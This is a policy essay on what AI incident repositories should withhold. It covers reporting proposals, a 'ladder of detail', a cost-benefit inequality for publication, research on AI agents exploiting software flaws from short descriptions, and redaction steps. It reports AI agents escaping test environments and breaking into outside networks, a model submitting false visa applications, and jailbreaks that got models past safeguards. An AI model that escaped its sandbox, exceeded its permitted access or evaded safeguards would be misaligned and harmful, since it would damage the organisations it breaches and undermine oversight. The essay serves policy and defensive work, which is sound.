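# Withholding hazardous details from public AI incident repositories

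## What AI incident records contain and why some cannot be published whole

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or showed a dangerous capability in use or in testing. Governments, companies and volunteer groups collect records of such events so that engineers and officials can learn from one failure before it happens again elsewhere, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions. A repository is a collection of these records. A clearinghouse receives incident reports, assesses them and passes them to the people who need them, and it may also run a repository.

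Most incident records are harmless to read. A few contain facts that would help a reader build a weapon or break into a computer network. A government body that receives such a record has to decide which parts to publish, who may see the rest, and how long to restrict access.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. They adopted a working definition that covers events that led to real harm and near misses that could have. They keep "issues" separate, meaning flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. The definition at the head of this section is broader because it also covers dangerous capabilities that testers find before anything has gone wrong. The record of such a finding may be the most dangerous document in the collection, even if it describes no victim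 or damage.

### The fields of a record

Collections use different forms, but a full record usually has seven fields: the date, the system involved, the harm, the cause, the method, the evidence and the remedy. The cause and the method are easy to confuse. The cause is what made the event possible, such as a gap in a test environment or a safeguard that failed to recognise a request. The method is the sequence of steps by which the AI system, or the person using it, got to the result. The evidence is whatever supports the account, such as logs, transcripts, test results and copies of files.

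Incident reports in older industries contain much the same fields. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) collects these industries' reporting rules as models for AI. A US laboratory must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if it lets an engineered organism escape containment. It must also provide a narrative with a timeline, detailed enough for a reader to understand what happened and what the consequences were. Nuclear plant operators give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a description of the incident with the date and time, then keep reporting on how well their protective measures are working. Ortega proposes that AI developers fill in a short form on the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and what they have done in response.

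### Why the most useful fields are the dangerous ones

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An accurate recipe for a toxin, for example, saves an attacker the time that a false one would waste. Bostrom contrasted his definition with a common presumption in favour of knowledge and spreading it, on which incident repositories rest. A hazardous detail is a part of an incident record that would help a reader cause serious harm.

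People consult a repository to prevent a repeat of something they did not witness. They can learn from the date and the harm that a problem exists and roughly how bad it is. To fix their own systems, they also need the cause, the method and often the evidence, but an attacker needs the same fields to reproduce the incident.

A worked example in Ortega's paper shows how quickly hazardous details can build up in an incident record, although he wrote it for a different purpose. In his scenario, a malicious user gets an AI model to help prepare deceptive emails aimed at employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports the incident within six hours. Some weeks later, a government agency opens an investigation and obtains the complete log of the user's inputs and the model's outputs. The agency learns from the log that the user had a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model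 past its safeguards. It then uses its access to the model to find other inputs that would have worked, and orders other developers to test their systems against the whole set. Each step helps the defenders, but the agency's file ends up containing a tested collection of working attacks that anyone who copied the file would also have.

The best-known public databases, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, accept reports of alleged incidents from anyone, then filter and publish them. They mostly avoid this problem because much of what they hold has already appeared in the press, so republishing it adds little for an attacker. But this also makes them less useful, and Wei and Heim note that such databases often lack the information that safety learning requires. A government body that takes reports directly from developers can get that information, but it is more hazardous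 to publish.

US agencies faced a choice of this kind on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In the sentences that *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes from their joint statement, the agencies described the discoveries' rough reach and judged that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but gave no method. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, a call that technology companies supported, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). A network operator could act on such an announcement, but a cryptographer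 with no other information could not check it.

Incident records can also omit details for privacy or commercial reasons, not only because the details are hazardous. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a set of incidents in October 2026, it described four types of unintended behaviour but did not name the outside organisations involved. Business Standard reported that some of them had asked not to be named. Victims' names usually don't help an attacker, and neither do most trade secrets. Omitting them may be justified, but only on privacy or commercial grounds, and a repository that classes them as security omissions will withhold more than the hazard requires.

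### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make the problem easier to follow. Neither contains any technical content, and neither needs any.

In Case A, a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent escapes the test environment and enters an outside company's network through a flaw in its server software. Many other organisations run the same software, and its maker has not yet fixed the flaw.

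In Case B, a public chat model gives a user accurate help towards a biological weapon. The developer's monitoring detects the conversation and stops it, but only after the user has received some of the answers.

| Field | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Day of the intrusion | Day of the conversation |
| System | Agent under test, with its tools and test environment | Chat model in public use |
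| Harm | Unauthorised entry into one company; many others exposed | No injury yet; one user is closer to a weapon |
| Cause | Gap in the test environment; flaw in the server software | Safeguards that failed to recognise the request |
| Method | The agent's route out, and its use of the flaw | The wording that got past the safeguards, and the answers |
| Evidence | The agent's logs and the company's server logs | The transcript |
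| Remedy | A patch from the software maker; a tighter test environment | A closed account and better safeguards |

The two cases diverge in the last row. Once the software maker issues a patch and its customers install it, the flaw in Case A loses most of its value to an attacker, and students of computer security can read a full description of it. In Case B the developer can close the user's account and strengthen the model. The wording that got past the safeguards may then stop working, at least on that model, so this part of the record could become safe to publish in time. But the biological content will still be accurate in ten years, whatever anyone does to the model that produced it.

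In Case B, the method and the evidence are also harder to separate, because the answers contain both the method and nearly everything that shows how serious the event was. In Case A, an editor can describe the intrusion in general terms and leave the logs in a restricted file, the part of an incident record that the public does not see.

Several real incidents resemble Case A. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more: an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and a Google Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the portal breach, and did so by writing to a general public inbox.

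### What the main US proposals offer

The main proposals for a US reporting system have a good deal to say about confidentiality and very little about hazardous detail.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, most likely at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The hub would accept reports of dangerous capabilities as well as actual harms, so both invented cases would qualify. Only government agencies could see sensitive specifications of AI systems. The public would have some access to the data, often in less detail. People reporting incidents could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else.

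Croxton and colleagues also describe a level of access between the government's and the public's. Organisations that report incidents might receive earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. A contributor would keep this privilege if it let an anonymous, redacted version of its own report circulate, and would lose it if it refused to have the report shared. A separate proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (those that serve both defence and attack) addresses which outsiders should hear early about a danger.

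*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps most of this design. It puts more weight on legislation, because a statute could guarantee confidentiality and strict cybersecurity for whatever the hub receives. Robusto argues that without such guarantees, existing systems mostly store incidents that the media has covered. Both memos recommend forms that accept a lot of information but require very little.

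Both memos use confidentiality to protect the reporter. Companies will not volunteer their failures if they expect the hub to leak their secrets, so the hub promises to keep them. This is sensible, but it protects the wrong details when the aim is to withhold hazardous information. The developer in Case B would probably most want to hide its own name, which would not help anyone build a weapon. The biology in the transcript is not the developer's trade secret, so a rule that redacted only commercially sensitive material could let it through to every other contributor. Neither memo includes a test for distinguishing hazardous details from merely embarrassing ones.

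Ortega's regime would be compulsory. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event. The agency could then demand records and access to the model, and could order changes at every relevant developer. Case B fits this scheme well because it would contradict a claim that the model gives no dangerous help with biology. Case A falls outside it because Ortega covers only models already in public use, though he accepts that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too.

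Ortega sets no rule for what the agency may publish or how it must protect the information it holds. In his scenario, the agency warns the grid operators, passes details of the attacker to law enforcement, and requires other developers to run tests that it built from the incident. The people who can apply the lesson therefore receive it without a public entry. But researchers outside those companies would learn nothing, and the public could not judge whether the agency had handled the incident well.

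### Where policy stood in December 2026

During the summer of 2026 the White House drew up a framework for overseeing the most powerful AI models and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, a 9 September report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting in early August at which officials showed companies the final version but did not let them scan or photograph it. The companies have had to work largely from memory. According to the same sources, the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release, as happens in Case A. Congress had also not passed a law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate one.

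State law covers part of the gap. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and has its own confidentiality rules for these reports. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use narrow definitions, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the same of the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements.

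The federal position changed in October. On the 8th, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up at the start of the month, declared that AI companies had a national security obligation to report such incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the declaration named no penalties and no means of enforcement.

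Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the affected parties and the public, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Full openness does little harm when the incident is a false visa application, but a developer that applied the same standard literally to Case B would publish the whole transcript, including any hazardous details.

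Work on a reporting process began in the middle of the month. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies use a new term, "SI control incident" (the administration now calls AI "super intelligence"), for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Case A meets that definition. Case B apparently does not, because a hostile user asked the model for what it gave, and the agencies treat actions that an adversary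 directs as instructed. A reporting system that used only this definition would therefore miss Case B, whose record is the hardest to publish.

Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force had 120 days from its founding on 4 October to make recommendations, so the deadline is in early February 2027.

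By November officials were also discussing incentives, but reports differ on what they proposed. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that they urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* supports Geller's account, reporting that officials were looking for ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. If Geller is right, the relief might encourage a victim like the company in Case A to hand over its server logs, but it would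 give the developer in Case B no new reason to report.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Australia agreed to consider compulsory notification of AI incidents within fixed deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian.

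In Washington, the task force met on 3 December with the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no milestone for creating a process to report incidents to the government or the public.

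## Deciding which details are hazardous

The US proposals lack a test for deciding which details are hazardous. Such a test has to assess each detail separately, because almost every serious incident record mixes harmless facts with facts that would help an attacker.

### The ladder of detail

One way to start is to sort the contents of a record by how much they would help someone repeat the incident. Five levels are enough for most records.

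| Rung | Case A | Case B | What most readers gain | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. That an incident happened | An agent left its test environment | A chat model gave dangerous help | A lot: they learn that the problem exists | Almost nothing beyond the idea |
| 2. The harm that followed | One company entered, others exposed | No injury; one user closer to a weapon | A lot: they can judge how serious it was | Little |
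| 3. The class of capability | Breaking into computer networks | Help with biological weapons | Some: they know which safeguards to check | A hint about where to look |
| 4. The general method | The kind of flaw and the kind of software | How the user disguised the request; the topics of the answers | A lot for specialists, little for others | Often a good deal |
| 5. Reproducible steps or artefacts | The exact flaw, the commands, the logs | The exact wording and the transcript | Something for the few who must repair or verify | Nearly everything |

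The first few levels of detail give readers most of the value, and later ones add little. With the first three, a legislator can count incidents, compare developers and ask whether the regulator acted. Hazard usually stays low over the first few levels and then rises steeply, because an attacker already knows that networks can be broken into and lacks only a way in. A repository that publishes only the levels before that rise keeps most of the value and avoids most of the hazard.

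The ladder is only a rough guide, since a low rung can sometimes be dangerous by itself. Bostrom separates data hazards, where specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus is dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without details. If nobody had suspected that chat models could help with some kind of weapon, attackers would also learn something new from the third rung. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this possibility by proposing a US clearinghouse that would tell defenders about a dangerous capability before the public learned it existed, to give them as much time as possible to prepare.

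### Marginal uplift

How hazardous a detail is depends on its marginal uplift, which is how much it helps a malicious reader beyond what that reader could already find or work out. An assessor can estimate this uplift by asking whether the detail is already public and who could use it. How much the uplift matters depends on how severe the worst use would be, whether anyone can repair the weakness, and what defenders gain from knowing about it.

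Whether something is already public is a matter of degree. In Case A, nobody outside the investigation knows the flaw, so describing it would help an attacker a great deal. In Case B, every sentence of the transcript might appear in some textbook, and an assessor who checked them one at a time could pass them all. But the user lacked the model's selection of the relevant facts, its ordering of them and its answers to follow-up questions. The mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces combine to reveal a secret, is a related problem. An official entry can also confirm which public information is correct. Someone who has found ten contradictory recipes online would learn a lot from seeing which one a government considered dangerous.

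An incident transcript is rarely useful to everyone. A state weapons laboratory doesn't need it, and a person with no training or equipment may be unable to use it. It probably helps most the people in between, who have some skill but are stuck on a particular step. AI agents make this group bigger because they supply skills that their users lack.

The two invented cases differ most clearly in how severe the harm could be and whether the problem can be fixed. At worst, misuse of the flaw in Case A would be expensive, while misuse of the answers in Case B would cause an epidemic, and only the flaw can be patched.

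Defenders such as the hospitals and banks that run the vulnerable software in Case A would benefit greatly from knowing about the flaw, but the repository may be able to tell them privately. Only the benefit to people it can't reach privately counts in favour of publication. These people include small firms that appear on no contact list, outside researchers, and citizens who want to know whether the developer was careless.

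### The publication inequality

These answers fit into one line. Withhold a detail when

(P − Q) × L > B

where P is the probability that someone misuses the detail if the repository publishes it, Q is the probability of the same misuse if the repository withholds it, L is the loss the misuse would cause, and B is the benefit of publishing. The left side is the expected harm that publication adds. Q matters because attackers find things out for themselves, and a repository can't prevent harm that would happen anyway.

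The numbers in the following table are invented. The detail at issue is the description of the software flaw in Case A and the biological content of the answers in Case B.

| | P | Q | Loss (L) | Added expected harm | Benefit (B) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before the patch | 25% | 5% | $200 million | $40 million | $10 million | Withhold |
| Case A, after the patch | One point above Q | – | $200 million | $2 million | $10 million | Publish |
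| Case B, at first | 0.3% | 0.2% | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | Withhold |
| Case B, after the developer improves its model | 0.3% | 0.2% | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | Withhold |

Before the patch, publishing the description raises the chance of an attack in Case A by 20 percentage points. The added expected harm is 20% of $200 million, or $40 million, which is four times the benefit, so the repository should withhold the description. After the patch, publication raises the chance by one point and the added expected harm is $2 million, so the repository should publish. With these figures, the added expected harm equals the $10 million benefit when publication raises the chance of an attack by five points.

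The difference between P and Q can shrink for two reasons. P falls as customers install the patch. Q may also rise at first, because attackers can compare the old software with the new and work out what the maker changed. During that period, customers who haven't updated are in danger, and leaving the details out of the repository does little to protect them.

In Case B, the developer's repair doesn't change the calculation, because a reader could use the answers without any model. The result might reverse if other people published the same material, which would raise Q to P, or if a new vaccine reduced the loss. The repository can't control either, and both could take decades. The repository should separately assess the wording that got past the safeguards, and check that this wording doesn't also work on other companies' models before publishing it.

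### Problems with the inequality

The probabilities are guesses. Nobody can observe the same incident both with and without a published entry, so an assessor gets little feedback and may never learn whether past estimates were any good. This matters less when the margin is wide. In Case A before the patch, an official only needs to be confident that the difference is more than five points, not that it is 20. When the estimate is close to the break-even point, the inequality gives little guidance, and it becomes relevant that a repository can later publish details it has withheld but can't take back those it has published. If better information is likely within weeks, waiting usually does little harm.

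Catastrophic losses cause a worse problem. Suppose the worst use of a detail would cost $1 trillion and publishing it would bring $10 million in benefits. The repository should withhold the detail if publication raises the probability of the disaster by more than one in 100,000. No one can estimate this kind of risk well enough to tell one in 100,000 from zero. An official who can describe any way a detail might lead to a pandemic can therefore justify withholding it, so the inequality no longer helps decide which biological details to withhold.

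If L includes remote disasters, part of the remedy is to include in B the remote disasters that openness prevents. For example, publishing how a safeguard failed may lead another developer to fix the same weakness, which might also lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. An assessor can also require a specific account of who would use the detail and which obstacle it would remove for them. In Case B, such an account is easy to give for the transcript but much harder for the date of the conversation.

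Accountability is hard to include in the calculation because it has no market price. The public entry for Case A lets people ask why the developer's test environment had a gap, and whether the government learned of it in time. It is hard to say whether that is worth $10 million or $100 million. The agency choosing the figure may also have an interest in a low value for B if the record shows that the agency was slow, since a calculation that looks sound would then hide its mistake.

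### Alternatives to case-by-case weighing

A repository could instead keep a fixed list of forbidden details, such as working attack code for unpatched software or any instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Junior staff can apply a list quickly, reporters can predict the result, and a senior official has less room to interpret it selectively in an embarrassing case. For catastrophic hazards, a list also avoids arguments about probabilities that nobody knows.

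Lists of forbidden details, however, keep harmless material secret after it has appeared in textbooks, and they omit dangers that nobody foresaw. They also need good definitions, which are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a 2023 US executive order, which named help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. Many of the experts they interviewed found the existing definitions too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warned that unclear definitions could produce both too many reports and too few, and a vague list of forbidden details would probably have similar effects on publication.

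The opposite approach is a presumption of openness, under which the repository publishes every detail unless an official writes down the specific harm that publishing it would cause. An official who publishes a detail that someone then uses in an attack may lose his job, but nobody will trace an attack to a warning that he failed to publish. Without the presumption, officials will therefore withhold too much. The presumption also gives accountability some weight without requiring anyone to quantify its value. The drawback is that the harm from a new kind of hazard is hardest to specify when publication would do the most damage, and a presumption with a short deadline could force the repository to publish a detail before anyone understood it.

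Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed a simple rule of the first kind in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Their team at Anthropic had used a new AI model to find thousands of serious software flaws. They published full accounts of attacks on two flaws that had been patched for over a year, reasoning that this added no risk. They withheld details of the unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the total. In Case A, this rule gives much the same answers as the inequality with far less effort, but it doesn't help in Case B.

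A presumption of openness suits the first two rungs of the ladder, where the hazard is usually small and accountability matters most. A fixed prohibition suits the top rung for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The inequality is most useful for the details in between, and for software flaws at any rung, because the losses there are finite and a repair can change whether a detail should be withheld.

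### How little detail an AI system needs

In software, less and less detail is needed to make the description of a flaw hazardous. Security organisations list known flaws in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, with a short description of each so that administrators know what to update. People who find flaws often keep the attack code to themselves. Publishing the description and withholding the code was reasonable when it took an expert to turn one into the other. In an earlier study, 43 people with security expertise spent a combined 3,600 hours or more reproducing 368 flaws in Linux.

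Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a chain of AI agents that take an entry from a vulnerability catalogue, rebuild the vulnerable software, write code that triggers the flaw, and check that the code works. The agents reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. More than half of the flaws they reproduced had no demonstration code in their public records.

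The same researchers then in effect tested the ladder, and removing details gave worryingly little protection. They took 15 flaws that the agents could reliably reproduce from a full record and removed parts of that record. Without the security advisory, which often contains instructions, the agents reproduced 11. Without the patch they reproduced 10, and with only the short description they still reproduced 9. In one case the description was a single sentence, and the agents needed two attempts, 20 minutes and $4.50. The researchers chose easier flaws for this test, so the 60% success rate with only the description would be too high for flaws in general.

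Two other experiments found that detail mattered more. *PoCo* (2025) tested an agent on nine flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agent produced one correct attack from summaries of about 30 words, three from explanations of about 200 words, and five from step-by-step accounts of about 460 words. For one flaw, more detail hurt, because the agent followed the steps too literally and failed. *CyberGym* (2025) covered 1,507 flaws. An agent using GPT-4.1, now an old model, triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of cases when it had only the program's code, and in roughly 9% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.

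Triggering a software flaw often only crashes the program. A serious attacker wants to take control of the program, which is harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with a description and an input that triggered it, and allowed two hours per flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took control in 157 cases (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt. The researchers had switched off standard defences such as the random placement of code in memory. With the defences back on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

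Carlini and colleagues reported a higher success rate on a more selective set. Mythos Preview chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. It started with only each flaw's catalogue number and a reference to its patch. One of the harder attacks took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the costs are plausible given other work. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reproduced Linux kernel flaws for $4 to $5 per attempt, in about 20 minutes each.

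Some evidence points the other way. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 agents on 80 flaws in web software. The agents handled simple flaws in code libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login, and did badly when information was incomplete. Results also depend heavily on which flaws the researchers pick. *FORGE* (2026), which reviews earlier work, lists one experiment in which GPT-4 agents exploited 87% of 15 known flaws from their descriptions, and another in which the best system exploited 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications.

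The failures of 2025 are weak reassurance, though, because the models have improved so quickly. An assessor who judged a description safe because models couldn't use it would have been wrong within months. In the ExploitGym tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 15 cases, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview. On a set of patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Carlini and colleagues got two working attacks from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos Preview.

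Safeguards on public models help more. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under special programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters. When they turned the default filters back on for GPT-5.5, every attempt failed, most before the agent had taken any action. An attacker could use a model without filters, but such models have been weaker so far. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, triggered 64% of the flaws in the test but took control in none.

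### What this means for the safe level of detail

AI agents raise P in the inequality. A short description of an unpatched flaw used to help only experts, but now it can help anyone with a capable agent and a few dollars per attempt. Agents also raise Q, because they can find flaws without any description, so better attackers do not automatically make secrecy more valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in Case A, before the patch, Q rises from 5% to 15% while P stays at 25%. The added harm from publishing falls from 40 million dollars to 20 million. If P also rises to 50%, the added harm is 70 million. Both results favour withholding.

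After the patch is out, the effect on Q may dominate. Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents 100 vulnerable programs in compiled form, as users receive them, along with the patched versions but no description. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, identified the flaw in 88 programs and took control of 20, at about $28 per program. On a smaller set of 20 programs, access to the patched version raised its rate of full control from 10% to 25%. On a set of 50 programs, adding a written description changed the rate from 24% to 20%, a difference small enough to be chance. A short description therefore seems to add little for the strongest attackers once the patch is out. Publishing a working attack, the top rung, would still save an attacker the hardest part of the job until most customers had updated, since Codex failed to take control of 80 of the 100 programs.

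For Case A, this suggests disclosing less before the patch than an editor might have a few years ago. The public entry could give the first three rungs, but even a 30-word account of the flaw may be too much. The name of the affected software is also hazardous, because an attacker who doesn't know which program to examine has to search far more widely. In all the main experiments, the agents either received the vulnerable program or had enough information to obtain it. Once the patch is out, the repository can name the software and describe the flaw, which may persuade slow customers to update. European Union law has its own test for when authorities may delay such information.

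None of this evidence transfers directly to Case B. An agent that attacks software can test each attempt in seconds and correct its mistakes, while someone making a biological weapon has to do slow physical work that a text model can't do for them. The software experiments do not show that a short description of the conversation in Case B would be enough to build anything. But a biological weapon could do so much more harm that a repository would be unwise to rely on this difference when deciding what to publish.

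### Imitation

A report can also increase risk just by drawing attention to a possibility, even if everybody could already have known about it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. In a 1999 memo that the Wall Street Journal later recovered from a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

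The best measurements of imitation come from research on suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting on suicide had almost no measurable effect. The evidence on mass shootings is disputed. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) estimated that each mass killing with a firearm in the United States led to at least 0.3 more. But Lankford and Tomek (2018) examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no more clustering than chance would produce.

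These are at best rough guides for AI incidents, which have different causes and perpetrators. But if merely reporting Case A raised the chance of an attack by 13%, from 5% to 5.65%, the added harm would be 1.3 million dollars, well below the hypothetical benefit of 10 million. Imitation alone would not justify hiding the incident. In Case B, the same 13% increase would raise the chance from 0.2% to 0.226% and add 26 million dollars of harm. If the benefit were only 10 million, that would justify hiding even the fact that the incident happened.

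That second result deserves little trust. It applies a figure drawn from people in a personal crisis to a project that would take months of planning and technical work, and it values the public's knowledge that a widely used product helped with a weapon at only 10 million dollars. The gap between 13% and 30% in the suicide research is more useful in practice. Naming the method was associated with a larger increase, so a repository that withholds the method may reduce imitation as well as uplift. It can also keep its entries dull by not praising the attacker's ingenuity or giving the technique a memorable name.

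## Dividing a record into a public entry and a restricted file

After an assessor has judged which details are hazardous, an editor has to produce two documents from the incident record. Anyone may read the public entry. The restricted file holds the complete record, so approved readers need only that file.

### Redacting a record step by step

The editor starts by breaking a copy of the record into single statements and marking each with its rung on the ladder of detail. Marking whole fields would be too coarse. In Case A, the cause field records both a gap in the developer's test environment and a flaw in a particular server program. The gap mostly embarrasses the developer, while the flaw would help an attacker. Withholding the whole field would hide the developer's mistake along with the flaw.

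Next, the editor makes each hazardous statement more general until it is safe, and deletes it only if no safe version exists. In Case A, the name of the program becomes "server software". Writing a new sentence is better than blacking out part of the old one, because a black bar shows roughly how long the missing word is, and in a digital document the text may still be underneath. Screenshots and file names often repeat what the editor has cut from the text, so they need the same treatment.

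The public entry has to state what is missing and why. A label on each omission gives the kind of information withheld and the reason, with hazard, privacy and commercial secrecy listed as separate reasons. The label can itself reveal information, since an attacker learns more from "name of the database program" than from "name of the software".

The editor keeps the full record unaltered, with a list that links each cut in the public entry to the original passage. Without the list, a later reviewer couldn't easily tell a deliberate cut from a mistake. Each cut gets its own review date, because details in the same record can stay dangerous for very different lengths of time.

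Before publication, a colleague who has not seen the full record should try to work out the withheld details from the draft entry and a web search. An AI agent running on the repository's own computers can try the same thing. Such agents can often build an attack from a one-sentence description, so a draft that only a human has tested may be less safe than it seems.

### Two sample entries

The public entry for Case A might look like this before the software maker issues a patch. A real entry would name the developer.

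| Field | Case A: public entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| System | AI agent under test at Developer A |
| Harm | The agent entered one company's network without permission. Other organisations run the same software. |
| Cause | A gap in the test environment let the agent reach the internet. It then used a flaw in server software. |
| Method | Withheld |
| Evidence | Withheld |
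| Remedy | Developer A has closed the gap. The software maker is preparing a patch. |
| Withheld as hazardous | Exact date; name of the company; name of the software; description of the flaw; the agent's route and commands; both sets of logs |
| Next review | When the patch is out, and by 31 March 2027 at the latest |

The company's name counts as hazardous until the patch, because an attacker who knew it might find out which server software the company runs. The company may still ask to stay anonymous after that, but the label on its name would have to change from hazard to commercial secrecy.

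| Field | Case B: public entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| System | Chat model in public use, made by Developer B |
| Harm | No known injury. One user received part of an answer about a biological weapon. |
| Cause | The model's safeguards did not recognise the request. |
| Method | Withheld |
| Evidence | Withheld. Two government biologists have read the transcript and judge that it would help a trained person more than published sources do. |
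| Remedy | Developer B has closed the account and changed its safeguards. |
| Withheld as hazardous | The wording of the requests; the content of the answers; the transcript |
| Next review | Wording: 1 June 2027. Answers and transcript: 1 January 2032. |

The entry for Case B can give an exact date because the date doesn't help readers find the withheld details. The entry also has two review dates because, of those details, only the wording is likely to become harmless. The 2032 review will probably extend the restriction.

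### Four ways to reduce detail

An editor can delete a hazardous passage, replace it with a broader category, ask an expert to summarise it, or publish only a count across many incidents. The table applies each technique to the answers in Case B, using invented figures.

| Technique | What the public would read | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Withheld." | That the repository holds something it will not publish |
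| Broader category | "Help with a biological weapon." | Which safeguards failed |
| Expert summary | "Two biologists judge that the answers would help a trained person more than published sources do." | How serious the event was, if the reader trusts the biologists |
| Count | "Three of this year's 240 reports concerned biological weapons." | How common such events are, but nothing about this one |

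Deletion is quick and leaks least, so a cautious editor will tend to overuse it. For example, Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had also given its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. The published review rated the incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and concluded that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. An AI model's opinion of its own developer's report is weak evidence, and outsiders can't check it against the missing text. But the criticism is plausible, since few incidents are so hazardous that even a broad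 description of them is dangerous.

A broader category is safe only if it has many members. "Server software" covers hundreds of products, while "software for managing hospital pharmacies" might cover three.

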